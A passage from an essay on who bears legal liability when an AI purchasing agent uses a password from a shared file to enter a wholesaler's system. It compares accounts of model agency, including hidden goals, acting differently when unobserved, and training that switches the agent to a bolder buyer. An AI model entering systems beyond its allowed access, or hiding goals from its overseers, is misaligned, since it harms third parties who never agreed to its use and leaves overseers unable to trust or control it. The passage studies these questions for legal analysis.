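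The argument also supports a duty of care rather than automatic payment. A vendor that monitored its agents well and fixed problems promptly would have done what Voinea and colleagues ask, so the butcher might recover nothing from it. But they add that if grave harms keep recurring despite serious precautions, the responsible choice may be to withdraw the product. That point could come sooner for an agent that keeps entering strangers' systems than for a chatbot, because each intrusion harms someone who never agreed to use the agent.

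### If the character is not the agent

The character view may be wrong or incomplete, so the result should be tested against rival accounts. The table lists further inferences about which evidence each account would make more important in the butcher's case and how it would probably affect the companies' shares of liability.

| Account of the model | Evidence that matters most | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
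| The network only runs the characters | Who wrote or requested the buyer | More for the restaurant, or for a stranger who attacked the agent |
| Training built a switch between characters | What the training rewarded | More for the company that trained it |
| The network has hidden goals of its own | What tests could have revealed | More for the developer, though carelessness is harder to prove |
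| Another character plays the assistant | Whether the agent behaves differently when it seems unobserved | More for the developer |
| The model follows a story | What happened earlier in the session | More for whoever could have interrupted it |
| The model continues familiar text | How the file or web page presented the password | More for whoever exposed the agent to it |

Suppose the vendor rewarded its agent for completed orders. Training might produce a mechanism that switches the agent to a bolder buyer character whenever an order stalls, even though none of the characters cares about the vendor's completion rate. The restaurant's description of a polite buyer would then have made little difference, so the vendor should bear more of the loss. If the network instead had hidden goals that no available test could detect, a negligence claim against the developer might fail. That would strengthen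 the case for strict liability but would not make the butcher more responsible.

A court can investigate what caused the harm without deciding which account is true. It can ask experts to repeat the task without the restaurant's description, with a differently trained model, or with the password removed from the shared file. If the agent uses the login equally often without the description, the description was probably not a cause. However, the vendor may have replaced the model since the accident, and a copy of the wholesaler's system may not reproduce every input the agent received. A duty to preserve the model version and its instructions after a serious incident would help more than expert testimony about what language models are.

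Writers with opposite views of machine agency agree that humans should remain answerable. chorrocks denies that AI systems want anything, but argues that if they did, their agency would add to human responsibility without removing it. Arbel and colleagues think AI agents already pursue goals of their own, which emerge from training, instructions, users' requests and stored memories that no human fully controls. They would still trace every action to a human who might be liable.

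Whether the character or the network holds the goal would matter much more if a legislature penalized AI systems directly, as Arbel and colleagues propose. A penalty deters only if it reaches whatever holds the goal. If the character holds it, the restaurant could delete the ruthless buyer from its instructions, and the fine would fall on a scrupulous replacement. An operator like MJ Rathbun's could also move the character to another company's model. If the network holds the goal, fining one restaurant's agent might leave the same goal in place at every other business that uses the model.
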